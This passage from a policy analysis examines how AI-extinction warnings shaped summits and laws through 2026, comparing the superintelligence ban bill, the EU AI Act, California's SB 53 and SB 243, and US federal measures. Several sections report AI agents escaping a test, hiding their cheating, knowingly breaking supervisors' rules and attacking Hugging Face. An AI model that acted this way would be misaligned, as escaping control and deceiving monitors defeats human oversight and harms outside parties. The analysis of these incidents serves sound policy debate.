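The one-sentence statement on extinction appeared on 30 May 2023. Eight days later, the British government announced the world's first major summit on AI safety. That November, at Bletchley Park, the European Union and 28 countries, including China and the United States, signed a declaration that recognised the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The declaration was not binding, but Britain and the United States set up AI safety institutes around the same time, and several other countries followed.

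In April 2023, five weeks before the statement, Britain announced £100 million for the taskforce that became its institute, so the statement did not prompt that funding. Britain presented the taskforce partly as a way to build up national AI capabilities. Earlier warnings may have helped, since the open letter calling for a six-month pause had appeared in March. The US institute started with much less, up to $10 million from Congress for 2024.

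Public interest was brief. According to Trippenbach and colleagues, Google searches for "AI extinction" peaked at a low level when the statement appeared and barely changed after the Bletchley summit. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until August 2025, when news coverage of a teenager's suicide after conversations with a chatbot led to a surge. The researchers caution that search data are volatile and don't necessarily predict political action.

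Governments also began to emphasise safety less. France called its February 2025 summit the AI Action Summit, and US Vice President JD Vance told delegates he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. Britain soon renamed its institute the AI Security Institute, and the United States later dropped "safety" from its institute's name too. This decline fits Downs's account. Both institutes kept operating, which also fits his account, and the British one found and disclosed some of the break-ins of 2026.

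Some legislation still passed during the period of low attention. California passed its law on catastrophic risks from frontier models in September 2025, seven months after the Paris summit and a year before the next surge, so its supporters evidently didn't need widespread alarm to pass it.

### Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon announced that he had left Anthropic after four months, giving up his shares. He wrote that AI developers sincerely think their technology could wipe out humanity before the decade is over (Solender, 2026, *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*). Hubinger and other Anthropic employees publicly agreed. Coxon's post gained more than 100 million views within days, according to *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (The News International, 2026). The article argues that the quick confirmation from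 inside the company made him harder to ignore than earlier critics such as Hinton.

Dozens of members of Congress called for a "kill switch", a ban on superintelligence or a special committee on AI. Solender reports that the House had only four working days left before the November elections, and that Republican leaders showed little urgency. In Kingdon's terms, Congress had recognised a problem and had many proposals, but the politics were unfavourable. President Trump, who opposed new regulation, called the warnings a "HOAX", according to The Week's *Could regulations reduce the risk from Artificial Intelligence?* (2026).

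Supporters of new laws still tried to use the moment. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, pressed for a vote on their AI bill (Solender, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, 2026). Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, sought immediate passage of an AI Emergency Button Act, but the Senate blocked it (The Express Tribune, *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks*, 2026). By the end of the month, it was unclear whether senators could even introduce a bipartisan bill before the elections (Everett and Gold, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026). A Republican objection also stopped Senator Mark Warner's AI safety bill, though the Senate passed two of his less dramatic bills, on cybersecurity in health care and customer service at the tax agency (Belmore, *Warner vows to keep pushing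 AI safety bill*, 2026).

The warnings also made some people trust the AI industry's experts less. One senior Democrat told Solender that people who make such extreme predictions usually undermine their own credibility. Sharp (2026), in *Some of All Fears*, recommended treating frontier AI researchers as "fringe activists who are sometimes right but often wrong". He recalled that in 2019 OpenAI researchers had considered GPT-2, a weak model by today's standards, too dangerous to release. This distrust could be the defensive reaction that Witte describes, but people can also reject a warning because they find the evidence poor.

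### Statements and duties

The main responses outside Congress by early December 2026 were as follows.

| Date in 2026 | Response | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Late September | The United States and China agree to set up a channel for AI incidents | Communication between the two governments |
| 29 September | Trump and leading AI companies sign an accord at the White House | Voluntary internal controls, outside audits and oversight by company boards |
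| 9 November | Governments and companies sign the Paris Call | Promises on testing, shutdown mechanisms and incident reports, with no penalties |
| 23 November | The UN Secretary-General asks for a global framework on AI risks | Nothing yet; he wants countries to develop it within a year |
| 30 November | OpenAI's leaders propose limits on how far AI may exceed human ability | Nothing unless other laboratories agree |

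None of these imposes a legal duty on an AI company. The published texts and news reports don't mention any new public budget for AI safety either.

Trump called the White House accord "morally binding". *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the companies were already taking some of the steps or had previously promised to. The accord says it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time. If Congress did so, outside auditors could check a company's controls without the company's consent.

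The Paris Call is more detailed. In its text, published by Government.nl as *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), developers commit to disclosing known risks and to being able to shut down their models, including during training and internal use, which would cover the stage at which OpenAI's agents escaped. But they promise to support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". The Dutch government lists nine countries and nine companies as signatories, while Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, counts six countries and ten companies. The United States, China, Google and Meta are not among them. Stanciuc adds that the text sets no shared limits on risk, and that the French safety group CeSIA considers it too weak.

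UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked at a summit in Barbados for independent oversight and more openness about serious incidents and near misses, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The proposal from OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, reported in The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, went further than most companies' earlier promises, but it depends on rivals accepting the same limits. Executives linked to Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX have urged a slowdown, while the heads of Nvidia and Meta want to continue at full speed, according to The Brussels Times's *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026).

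On 28 September, OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns, according to Rugaber and colleagues. This was an immediate sacrifice for the company, but a company that halts a rollout voluntarily can resume it whenever it likes.

Three months is a short time to judge by. The Oil Pollution Act took almost a year and a half to pass, even with a wrecked tanker as evidence and drafts already in Congress. The record so far supports the claim that a catastrophic scenario mobilises attention, but not that it brings money or laws.

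### The scenario or the incidents?

Coxon's resignation was only one cause of what happened that autumn. TheWrap points out that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July and that Sanders and Casar had introduced their bill the week before Coxon's post. Sanders's office cited the agents' behaviour in support of the bill, so the incidents contributed to it.

The attack on Hugging Face fits Birkland's definition of a focusing event better than the resignation does, because it was sudden, harmful and suggested worse to come. But the rush of activity in Congress followed the resignation. The incidents seem to have influenced what people proposed, such as shutdown mechanisms and duties to report "AI control incidents", while the resignation better explains the timing. Coxon's warning might also have had less effect if AI agents had never escaped, and without the warning many people might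 have missed the significance of the escape.

Three episodes give a rough idea of what a catastrophic scenario and real incidents can each achieve. In 2023, a catastrophic scenario with no comparable incident led to summits, a declaration and the institutes. Reports of teenagers' suicides described real harm without mentioning extinction, and at least a dozen chatbot bills became state law in 2026. The alarm of September 2026 combined the scenario with real incidents, and had led to many promises but no federal law by early December. The comparison can't isolate the effect of the message, however, because state legislatures generally act faster than Congress and protecting children is popular with both parties.

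The chatbot laws are evidence that separate problems can move legislators. But Q3 concerns only action on the worst outcome, and a law on how chatbots talk to teenagers does little about agents that escape from a test. California's law on catastrophic risks came from people worried about catastrophes, not from rules on chatbots. This supports the view that somebody has to campaign on the worst outcome, though not that every AI campaign should lead with it.

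### The ozone comparison

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is probably the best precedent for organising policy around one vivid threat. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in spray cans and refrigerators, were damaging the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet light that can cause skin cancer. In 1985, British scientists reported that a hole in the layer was opening over Antarctica each spring. Two years later, governments agreed to cut CFC production by half. They later agreed to phase out CFCs completely, and every country eventually joined the treaty.

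| Condition | Ozone | AI |
|---|---|---|
| One vivid threat | Yes, a damaged ozone layer and more skin cancer | Partly; loss of control is vivid, but experts dispute it and fear other catastrophes too |
| One class of product | Yes, CFCs and a few related chemicals | No; the same model can do useful and dangerous work |
| Few producers | Yes; one company, DuPont, made about a quarter of the world's CFCs | Yes for frontier models, but open models follow within months |
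| Available substitutes | Yes for spray cans, and within reach for refrigerators | Only for some uses |

The only condition that AI clearly meets is the one about producers, and perhaps only for a while. The lack of substitutes may be the greatest obstacle. A refrigerator with a different coolant still keeps food cold, so consumers gave up very little, and DuPont could sell the replacement. A company that gave up superintelligence would have no equivalent to sell, and patients might lose cures that only such a system could find. Narrower AI tools could replace general-purpose models in some jobs, but not in all of them.

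The ozone hole played a smaller part in the Montreal Protocol than people often assume. Richard Benedick, the chief US negotiator, wrote in *Ozone Diplomacy* (1991) that the negotiators relied on models of the whole atmosphere rather than on the hole, because scientists had not yet established the hole's cause. They also arranged to review the science regularly. A frightening image may have increased public support for the treaty, but the diplomats needed something they could measure.

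A narrower AI agreement would be more like the ozone case. Governments could require the few companies that train frontier models to isolate their most dangerous tests from the internet. The companies could still sell their products, and inspectors would have a specific practice to check. The ozone precedent is therefore more encouraging for a treaty on how companies test models than for one on AI or superintelligence as a whole.

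### Mobilising with one message and legislating with another

If catastrophic scenarios attract attention but specific rules work better, campaigners could use a scenario to get AI onto the political agenda and then push for laws on one problem at a time. Guterres has done something similar. In September, he called "runaway artificial intelligence" one of three existential threats, alongside the climate crisis and inequality (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). In November, he gave the Security Council a list of separate problems and remedies, including common standards for frontier systems, accountability for companies and a treaty on autonomous weapons (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026).

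The alarm also gave others a chance to argue for using existing law. Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, wrote that law enforcers could already charge companies for releasing dangerous products, and should do so alongside any new efforts. Lind (2026), who quotes Khan in *‘AI extinction’ is the new Covid panic*, argues that existing laws, with some changes, are enough because "There is no 'one' AI".

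Kingdon's theory helps explain this variety, since everyone with a proposal tries to use the same policy window. The Barbados summit was about AI safety, yet its closing document called for investment in AI capacity in poorer countries, which may be a good idea but has little to do with preventing an AI takeover.

The message that wins attention also influences what the law covers. A voter who fears a rogue superintelligence is more likely to ask for an emergency shutoff than for an audit of hiring tools. If a legislator adds the audit to a bill about extinction risk, opponents can call the audit irrelevant. The Paris Call names cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control as priorities, but not discrimination, jobs or children. A Senate draft from September would let the federal government block unsafe models but would also override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington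 block unsafe models*). Depending on the wording, a bill that gained support from fear of catastrophe could weaken state protections against other harms.

Trippenbach and colleagues propose the reverse strategy. They would mobilise people around jobs and children, then press for safety testing, independent audits, liability and transparency, which could also help prevent catastrophes. They compare this to environmental policy, in which campaigns on air quality, wildlife and energy grew into a common agenda. But they acknowledge that a campaign about children might achieve only age limits on chatbots. Even a testing requirement could be too narrow, because a test of how a chatbot answers a suicidal teenager doesn't show whether an agent can escape onto the internet.

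What an incident-reporting law covers depends on its threshold. Such a law could in principle cover both a suicidal user and an escaped AI agent. But legislators in California, New York and Illinois had catastrophes in mind, and set thresholds so high that the attack on Hugging Face probably fell below them. Campaigners who want a lower threshold would do well to have the wording and the votes ready before the next alarm, since Congress may again have only a few days to act.

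## Laws and bills built each way

California's governor signed a law on catastrophic risks from frontier models on 29 September 2025 and a law on companion chatbots two weeks later. The legislature had passed both in the same session, so the two approaches can coexist. Together they can still leave some harms uncovered and regulate others twice. Whether they do depends on each law or bill's trigger (the fact that makes it apply), the duties it imposes, who enforces it, and which of the five risks it covers: hiring bias, chatbots harming minors, fraud, biological misuse and loss of control.

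### A ban on superintelligence

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Sanders and Casar introduced on 23 September 2026, is probably the clearest example of single-threat regulation. It would permanently ban developing or deploying superintelligence in the United States. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), it would also immediately pause work on "advanced" AI, which covers systems trained with at least 10^25 computing operations. Ten thousand chips, each doing 400 trillion useful operations a second, would reach that threshold in about 29 days. Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above it by mid-2025.

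The pause would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had a full staff and clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. They would also have to submit plans before development and get final approval before public release, as Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports. People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, a penalty Sanders and Casar compare to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face forced dissolution, commonly called the "corporate death penalty".

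The definition of superintelligence is the bill's weak point, because people need to be able to tell in advance whether something is a crime. The sponsors' summary of 3 September included systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. According to Stan's account of the bill as introduced, a system has to beat human performance in most domains or tasks. That is a higher bar, but "most" depends on which tasks a court counts. Suppose a model beats people at exam questions but not at projects that take months. It would be superintelligent on a test of 60 exam questions and 40 long projects, but not if those numbers were reversed. A court would also have to decide whether to compare the model with an average person or with the best expert in each field.

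The bill's second definition covers any system able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. This describes the danger more directly, but nobody can safely test whether a system has that ability. Developers also often learn what a model can do only after training it, when they would already have broken the law.

The sponsors added six "precursor" traits, defined in the bill as those that "could lead to" superintelligence, to catch dangerous systems earlier. The bill would ban developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one of these traits, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026). They include the ability to automate or greatly speed up AI research, to hack into computers, to help design weapons of mass destruction, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions.

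A regulator could test for these traits much more easily than for superintelligence, but today's models already have some of them. Reason, a libertarian magazine, points out that the sponsors' press release described current models as able to hack into computers and automate AI research. The permanent ban would therefore seem to cover systems already in use. Read literally, the trait of deceiving humans could include any chatbot that can bluff at poker. A hospital that had downloaded an open model with one of the traits might also be breaking the law, since the ban covers possession. The criminal penalties apply to reckless as well as intentional violations, and US courts can strike down a criminal law that doesn't give people fair notice of what it forbids.

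In the bill's defense, Casar told reporters that it would not pause all AI systems, and he spoke hopefully about medical breakthroughs. The September summary also describes an agency that would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, which suggests that a developer could make a banned model legal again. This would work less well for capabilities that are also useful, such as finding flaws in a hospital's software, which could help either the hospital's staff or a criminal.

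A supporter could instead accept that the ban covers today's models. Sanders compares AI development to racing towards a cliff, and anyone who thinks the cliff is close has a reason to stop the models that exist now. That position is consistent, but the bill would then ban much of current frontier AI, and its supporters would have to justify giving up the benefits that ITIF (2026) lists in its statement against the bill, such as faster medical research and lower costs for families.

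In November, Casar also proposed a narrower law, a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs and builds better AI. He said it might win Republican support. Reason notes that the September bill mentions this term only once and never defines it. Legislators could try to define it by measuring how much AI speeds up research, but the measurements are imprecise. METR's margin of error for Anthropic's recent speed-up ran from 1.5 to 2.8 times the earlier pace, so nobody could say with confidence whether the company had crossed a legal limit set at double that pace.

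Perhaps the best approach is to set safety standards by harm, without defining superintelligence. The physicist Max Tegmark, who supports a ban, favors this approach, according to Metaverse Imagen's *Should We Ban Artificial Superintelligence?* A developer would have to show, for example, that its system would not teach terrorists. Regulators approve medicines in a similar way, without defining the most dangerous possible drug. But this approach would turn the ban into a licensing law, and its success would depend on the quality of the tests. Legislators could also add other harms, such as harm to children, so the law would no longer address a single threat.

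As written, the bill covers loss of control, and its weapons trait covers biological misuse. It would do little about voice-cloning fraud or specialised hiring tools. Cappelletti reports that it is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. If it doesn't pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. The Alliance for Secure AI, which campaigns on the same danger, praised the sponsors but called for "a more measured approach". Stan (2026) reports in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* that more than 70 members of the House of Commons and the House of Lords asked the British government to support a ban proposed in a bill by the MP Alex Sobel. The government replied that this was not the right approach.

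### The Carolina Principles

The G20's Carolina Principles take nearly the opposite position. They call for governments to apply existing sector rules to new technologies "where appropriate", as MeriTalk quotes the text, and to avoid creating new regulatory bodies for AI, according to The Star. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said policymakers should not treat each emerging technology "as a first-of-a-kind policy problem", in remarks quoted by Forkast.

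The principles are non-binding, so they have no trigger, impose no duties on companies and name no enforcer. Their effect depends on what each country's agencies already do. US agencies already have some power over hiring bias, fraud, chatbots and biological misuse. But the consumer protection agencies that can act on chatbots were not set up to judge whether a chatbot is making a teenager dependent on it, and no sector regulator oversees an AI developer's internal tests.

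The principles offer an exception that governments could use for a risk no agency covers. It allows new regulation for "novel" considerations, according to IANS's *G20 seals pact on new emerging technologies principles* (2026). An AI agent that breaks out of a test and attacks another company seems novel enough to qualify. But the principles don't include advice about which rule to write, and a government would have to find an existing body to enforce it.

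The agreement's principles also favour rules on demonstrated harms over rules on hypothetical risks, according to TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators*. This preference makes the exception harder to use. It is sensible for hiring tools, whose mistakes an agency can correct, but not for a permanent loss of control. But the break-ins of 2026 are demonstrated harms, so a government could follow the principles and still require developers to isolate dangerous tests from the internet.

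The Carolina Principles and the Sanders-Casar bill directly contradict each other on whether to create a new AI regulator, and they also differ about acting on harms that haven't happened yet. They don't conflict on hiring, fraud or children, because the bill has no rules designed for those problems. A country could ban superintelligence and leave everything else to its existing agencies.

The principles also don't bind countries to one model. The European Union, a G20 member, already has an AI-specific law and an office to enforce part of it.

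### The EU's two-part law

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, which entered into force in August 2024, combines both approaches. One part regulates systems by their use and lists eight fields in which AI can be "high-risk", including education, policing, access to credit and employment. A tool that filters job applications is on the list regardless of which model it uses or how little computing power went into it. Its provider must manage risks, check the quality of its data, keep records, and design the tool so that people can oversee it. The employer also has duties, such as telling workers that it uses the tool. National authorities enforce these rules and can impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

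The list exempts systems that only verify whether people are who they claim to be, so a bank's voice-recognition check is not high-risk under this heading, although fraudsters can fool it with a cloned voice. The Act also requires people who publish deepfakes to label them, but a criminal is unlikely to comply. Protection against this kind of fraud therefore has to come mostly from European banking law.

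Companion chatbots aren't on the high-risk list either. The Act requires chatbots to make clear that they are machines, and it bans systems that exploit people's age to distort their behaviour in ways that cause significant harm. The ban could cover a chatbot that manipulates children. But a regulator would have to prove both the distortion and the harm, which is harder than checking whether a company followed a specific safety rule.

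The other part of the Act regulates general-purpose models. It requires developers to document how their models work and give information to businesses that build products on them, but exempts most free and open-source models. A company that turns a general-purpose model into a hiring tool needs this information to meet its own duties under the first part. Stricter rules apply to models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes if training took more than 10^25 operations. Nearly the same threshold would trigger a pause under the Sanders-Casar bill, but the Act instead requires developers to test these models, reduce the risks, protect the models from theft, and report serious incidents to the European Commission.

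In July 2025, the Commission published a code of practice that explains how developers can meet these duties. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign has to show in some other way that it complies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, while Meta refused. The code requires developers to assess four systemic risks in every case:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
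- loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model
- help with cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers

Developers must also look for other systemic risks, such as threats to public health or fundamental rights. The list is therefore a compromise between planning for one catastrophe and writing a rule for every harm. The code's fourth risk is mainly about mass persuasion, so it doesn't clearly apply to a chatbot that isolates one lonely teenager.

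The code has a lower threshold for reporting incidents than the American laws on catastrophic incidents, so it covers more kinds of harm. A developer has to report within 10 days of learning that its model was involved in a person's death, and within 15 days for serious harm to someone's physical or mental health. A teenager's suicide could therefore require a report, as could a cyberattack by an escaped agent.

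The Act is weaker on internal tests. It generally exempts research and testing before a product reaches the market. The Commission and the code apply risk management throughout a model's life, including before release, but it isn't clear how far the duties apply to a model that a company uses internally and never sells. The agents that attacked Hugging Face escaped during testing, so the duties are unclear at the stage that matters most for loss of control.

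The two parts have also moved at different speeds. The duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. The high-risk rules were due in August 2026, but the technical standards that companies needed were not ready. The Commission proposed a delay in November 2025. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed on new dates of December 2027 for the listed uses, including hiring, and August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as lifts and medical devices.

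On that timetable, the EU will have been enforcing its rules on systemic risks for 16 months before its rules on hiring tools apply. The Commission's reasons for the later date were unfinished standards and the burden on business. Rules for thousands of products in eight fields took longer to prepare than rules for a few dozen models. The gap looks like the neglect that critics of the nightmare scenario predict, but it did not come from a decision to put extinction first.

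### California's two laws

California put the two approaches in separate statutes. SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026 and applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations. Most of its duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally, which the EU's law covers less clearly. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law also protects employees who warn about catastrophic dangers. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

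SB 53 defines catastrophic risk by both size and cause. A single incident must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must also have one of a few causes, such as expert help with a biological weapon, a serious crime committed by a model without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from its developer's control. The law therefore covers biological misuse and loss of control, but not hiring bias or ordinary fraud. Even if unrelated frauds caused billions of dollars in total losses, they would not count as a single incident.

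The threshold for reporting incidents is more complicated. Reportable incidents include a loss of control that injures even one person. They also include a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if this shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and did not happen in an evaluation designed to provoke it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face tried to hide their cheating and acknowledged to one another that they were breaking their supervisors' rules, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). A regulator could argue that this met the deception test, but the attack injured nobody, and OpenAI could reply that it didn't materially increase the risk of a catastrophe. The attack was an obvious warning sign, and the law should make clear that such incidents must be reported.

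The computing threshold leaves another gap. A specialised model that designs proteins or viruses could help someone make a biological weapon even if its training took far fewer than 10^26 operations. President Biden's 2023 executive order set a threshold 1,000 times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and SB 53 has no equivalent.

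SB 243, the companion chatbot law, has no computing or revenue threshold. It applies to chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations, and it excludes bots that only provide customer service. Operators must have a procedure to prevent the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm, which includes referring users in danger to crisis services. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot must remind the user at least every three hours that it isn't human and that they should take a break. The operator must also take reasonable steps to prevent the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images for that user.

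Users harmed by a violation can sue for damages of at least $1,000 per violation, so the law can be enforced even if officials do nothing. But families have to find out about the violation first, and the strictest duties depend on what the operator knows about a user's age, so a company that avoids finding out has fewer duties. On the day he signed SB 243, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill that would have barred companies from offering minors companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of certain harms.

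SB 243 regulates the operator that offers the chatbot, which may not be the company that developed the model. If a small start-up builds a companion on a large company's model, the start-up has to follow the law, but the large company has no duty under it to make the model safer for teenagers. SB 53, the law on catastrophes, doesn't fill this gap, because one child's suicide doesn't meet its definition of a catastrophic risk.

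California regulated automated hiring systems through an existing agency, its Civil Rights Council. The council's regulations apply discrimination law to these systems and require employers to keep the relevant records for four years. The Carolina Principles recommend this approach. The regulations took effect in October 2025, two days after the governor signed SB 53.

### Washington's mixture

The US federal government has acted on the most advanced models without passing a law about them. In June 2026, an executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order explicitly did not require a licence. But on 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the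 government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the result works like a licensing system.

This arrangement avoids the definition problem in the Sanders-Casar bill, because officials can act against a particular model without defining superintelligence. But without a definition, developers can't easily tell in advance which models the government will object to, and outsiders can't judge whether officials treat companies equally. In November, The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) reported that the administration would not release details of the framework. Export controls are also a poor tool for making a chatbot safe for children, because they exist to protect national security and foreign policy interests.

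Senator Josh Hawley introduced one of the main bills on advanced models, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025), in September 2025. It would require developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to take part in a testing programme before releasing them, or pay at least $1 million a day. The bill aims at catastrophe but uses an existing department, since the Secretary of Energy would run the programme. The Energy Department already has experience with classified and dangerous research because it runs the laboratories that design nuclear weapons.

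Hawley's bill also defines superintelligence. According to Legisletter's *S. 2938*, the definition covers systems that can operate on their own for long periods, match or exceed human thinking in most domains, and potentially modify themselves to escape human control. This is hardly clearer than the definition in the Sanders-Casar bill, but a vague definition is much easier to defend in a research programme than in a criminal law. Officials would use Hawley's definition to decide what to study, and nobody would go to prison for misjudging whether a system met it. The duty to take part in testing would depend on a count of computing operations.

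The bill's opening section mentions civil liberties and healthy labour markets as well as national security. Testing a model before release could give Congress evidence on all three, but the bill wouldn't require an employer to correct a biased hiring tool. Like the Sanders-Casar bill, it will lapse in January unless Congress passes it.

Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, which Politico published in October 2026. Under the draft, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, as The Next Web reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Evaluators would not need a licence. Safety advocates considered the draft weaker than legislation already before Congress.

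Requiring proof in court would let a judge stop officials from using safety as an excuse to punish a company they disliked. Anthropic had recently seen how quickly officials could remove its models from the market. But the catastrophe must be "imminent", and a model that helps someone design a virus may contribute to a catastrophe only after months of laboratory work. OpenAI's discovery in May that an agent had reached the internet was a good reason to stop the tests before the attack on Hugging Face, yet a court probably would not have found that a catastrophe was imminent. If the worst outcome is irreversible, a government needs to act on earlier and weaker evidence than this standard allows.

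Congress could let officials impose a short suspension when a model fails a defined safety test, and require them to go to court to extend it. The government would then not have to wait for proof of imminent disaster before acting.

The draft would also override some state laws. Anthropic said the wording of that provision was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. Overriding only state laws on catastrophic risk might void SB 53 but would leave SB 243 in force, while overriding state laws on AI models in general might void both.

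Federal legislators have written problem-specific bills too. The Safeguarding Consumers from Advertising Misconduct Act would prohibit online platforms from showing fraudulent advertisements for payment without taking reasonable steps to stop them. It would apply whether a person or an AI system wrote the advertisement. It has Republican and Democratic sponsors, but in June 2026 Steptoe (2026) listed it as only introduced, so problem-specific bills can stall in Congress too.

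### Gaps and costs

Rules triggered by catastrophic risk tend to cover the right companies but too few of the harms those companies can cause. SB 53 gives California a good deal of information about the largest developers, but it doesn't require their published plans to explain how they protect children. Sector rules tend to have the opposite gap. They cover employers, banks and chatbot operators, but nobody inside the laboratory where a dangerous agent might first escape. The attorneys general who sued OpenAI had to use general consumer and nuisance laws partly for this reason.

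Having both kinds of rule costs money. In its 2021 impact assessment, the European Commission estimated that an average high-risk system would cost about €170,000, and that compliance would add €6,000 to €7,000 and verification another €3,000 to €7,500. Together, these would add between 5% and 9% to the price. The estimate is old and came from the institution that proposed the law, but it suggests that rules for specific uses are a moderate expense spread over many products. Rules for frontier models apply to a few companies, most of which can afford to comply.

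Having two sets of rules can also duplicate oversight, since a company that builds both a model and a hiring tool may have to deal with the Commission about the model and national authorities about the tool. In 2025, the Commission proposed putting its AI Office in charge of most systems whose developer also made the underlying model. This would reduce the overlap without removing either set of rules. Legislators could also reduce overlap in incident reporting by creating one form with a low reporting threshold and letting the agency that receives it pass each report to the right regulator.

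Agencies that enforce either kind of rule also compete for officials who understand AI. A new department like the one in the Sanders-Casar bill would need hundreds of specialists, and some would probably come from the agencies that oversee banks and employers. This is the most realistic way a law about one catastrophe could weaken the rules on other harms, and it depends more on budgets than on legal wording. The comparison below shows that the texts themselves conflict very little.

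| Text | Status in December 2026 | Trigger | Main duties | Enforcer | Risks it reaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Bill | Superintelligence, a precursor trait, or 10^25 operations | Ban; pause, then approval | New Department of AI | Loss of control, biological misuse |
| Carolina Principles | Agreed, non-binding | None | None for companies | None | Only those that existing agencies cover |
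| EU AI Act: high-risk uses | Due to apply from December 2027 | Use in a listed field | Risk management, records, human oversight | National authorities | Hiring bias |
| EU AI Act: systemic risk | In force | More than 10^25 operations, or designation | Testing, security, incident reports | European Commission | Biological misuse, loss of control; harm to minors partly |
| California SB 53 | In force | More than 10^26 operations; revenue above $500 million for most duties | Published plans, incident reports, whistleblower protection | State attorney general | Biological misuse, loss of control |
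| California SB 243 | In force | Companion chatbot | Suicide prevention, reminders, limits on sexual content | Users who sue | Chatbots harming minors |
| June executive order | In force, voluntary | Leading model before release | Early government access | None | Unclear, because the details are secret |
| Export controls on models | Used in June 2026 | Officials' decision | Withdrawal of a model | Commerce Department | National security risks |
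| AI Risk Evaluation Act | Bill | More than 10^26 operations | Testing before release | Energy Department | Loss of control, biological misuse |
| Anthropic's draft | Under revision | Imminent catastrophic risk, for blocking a model | Withholding a blocked model | Courts, at the government's request | Catastrophic misuse and loss of control, if imminent |
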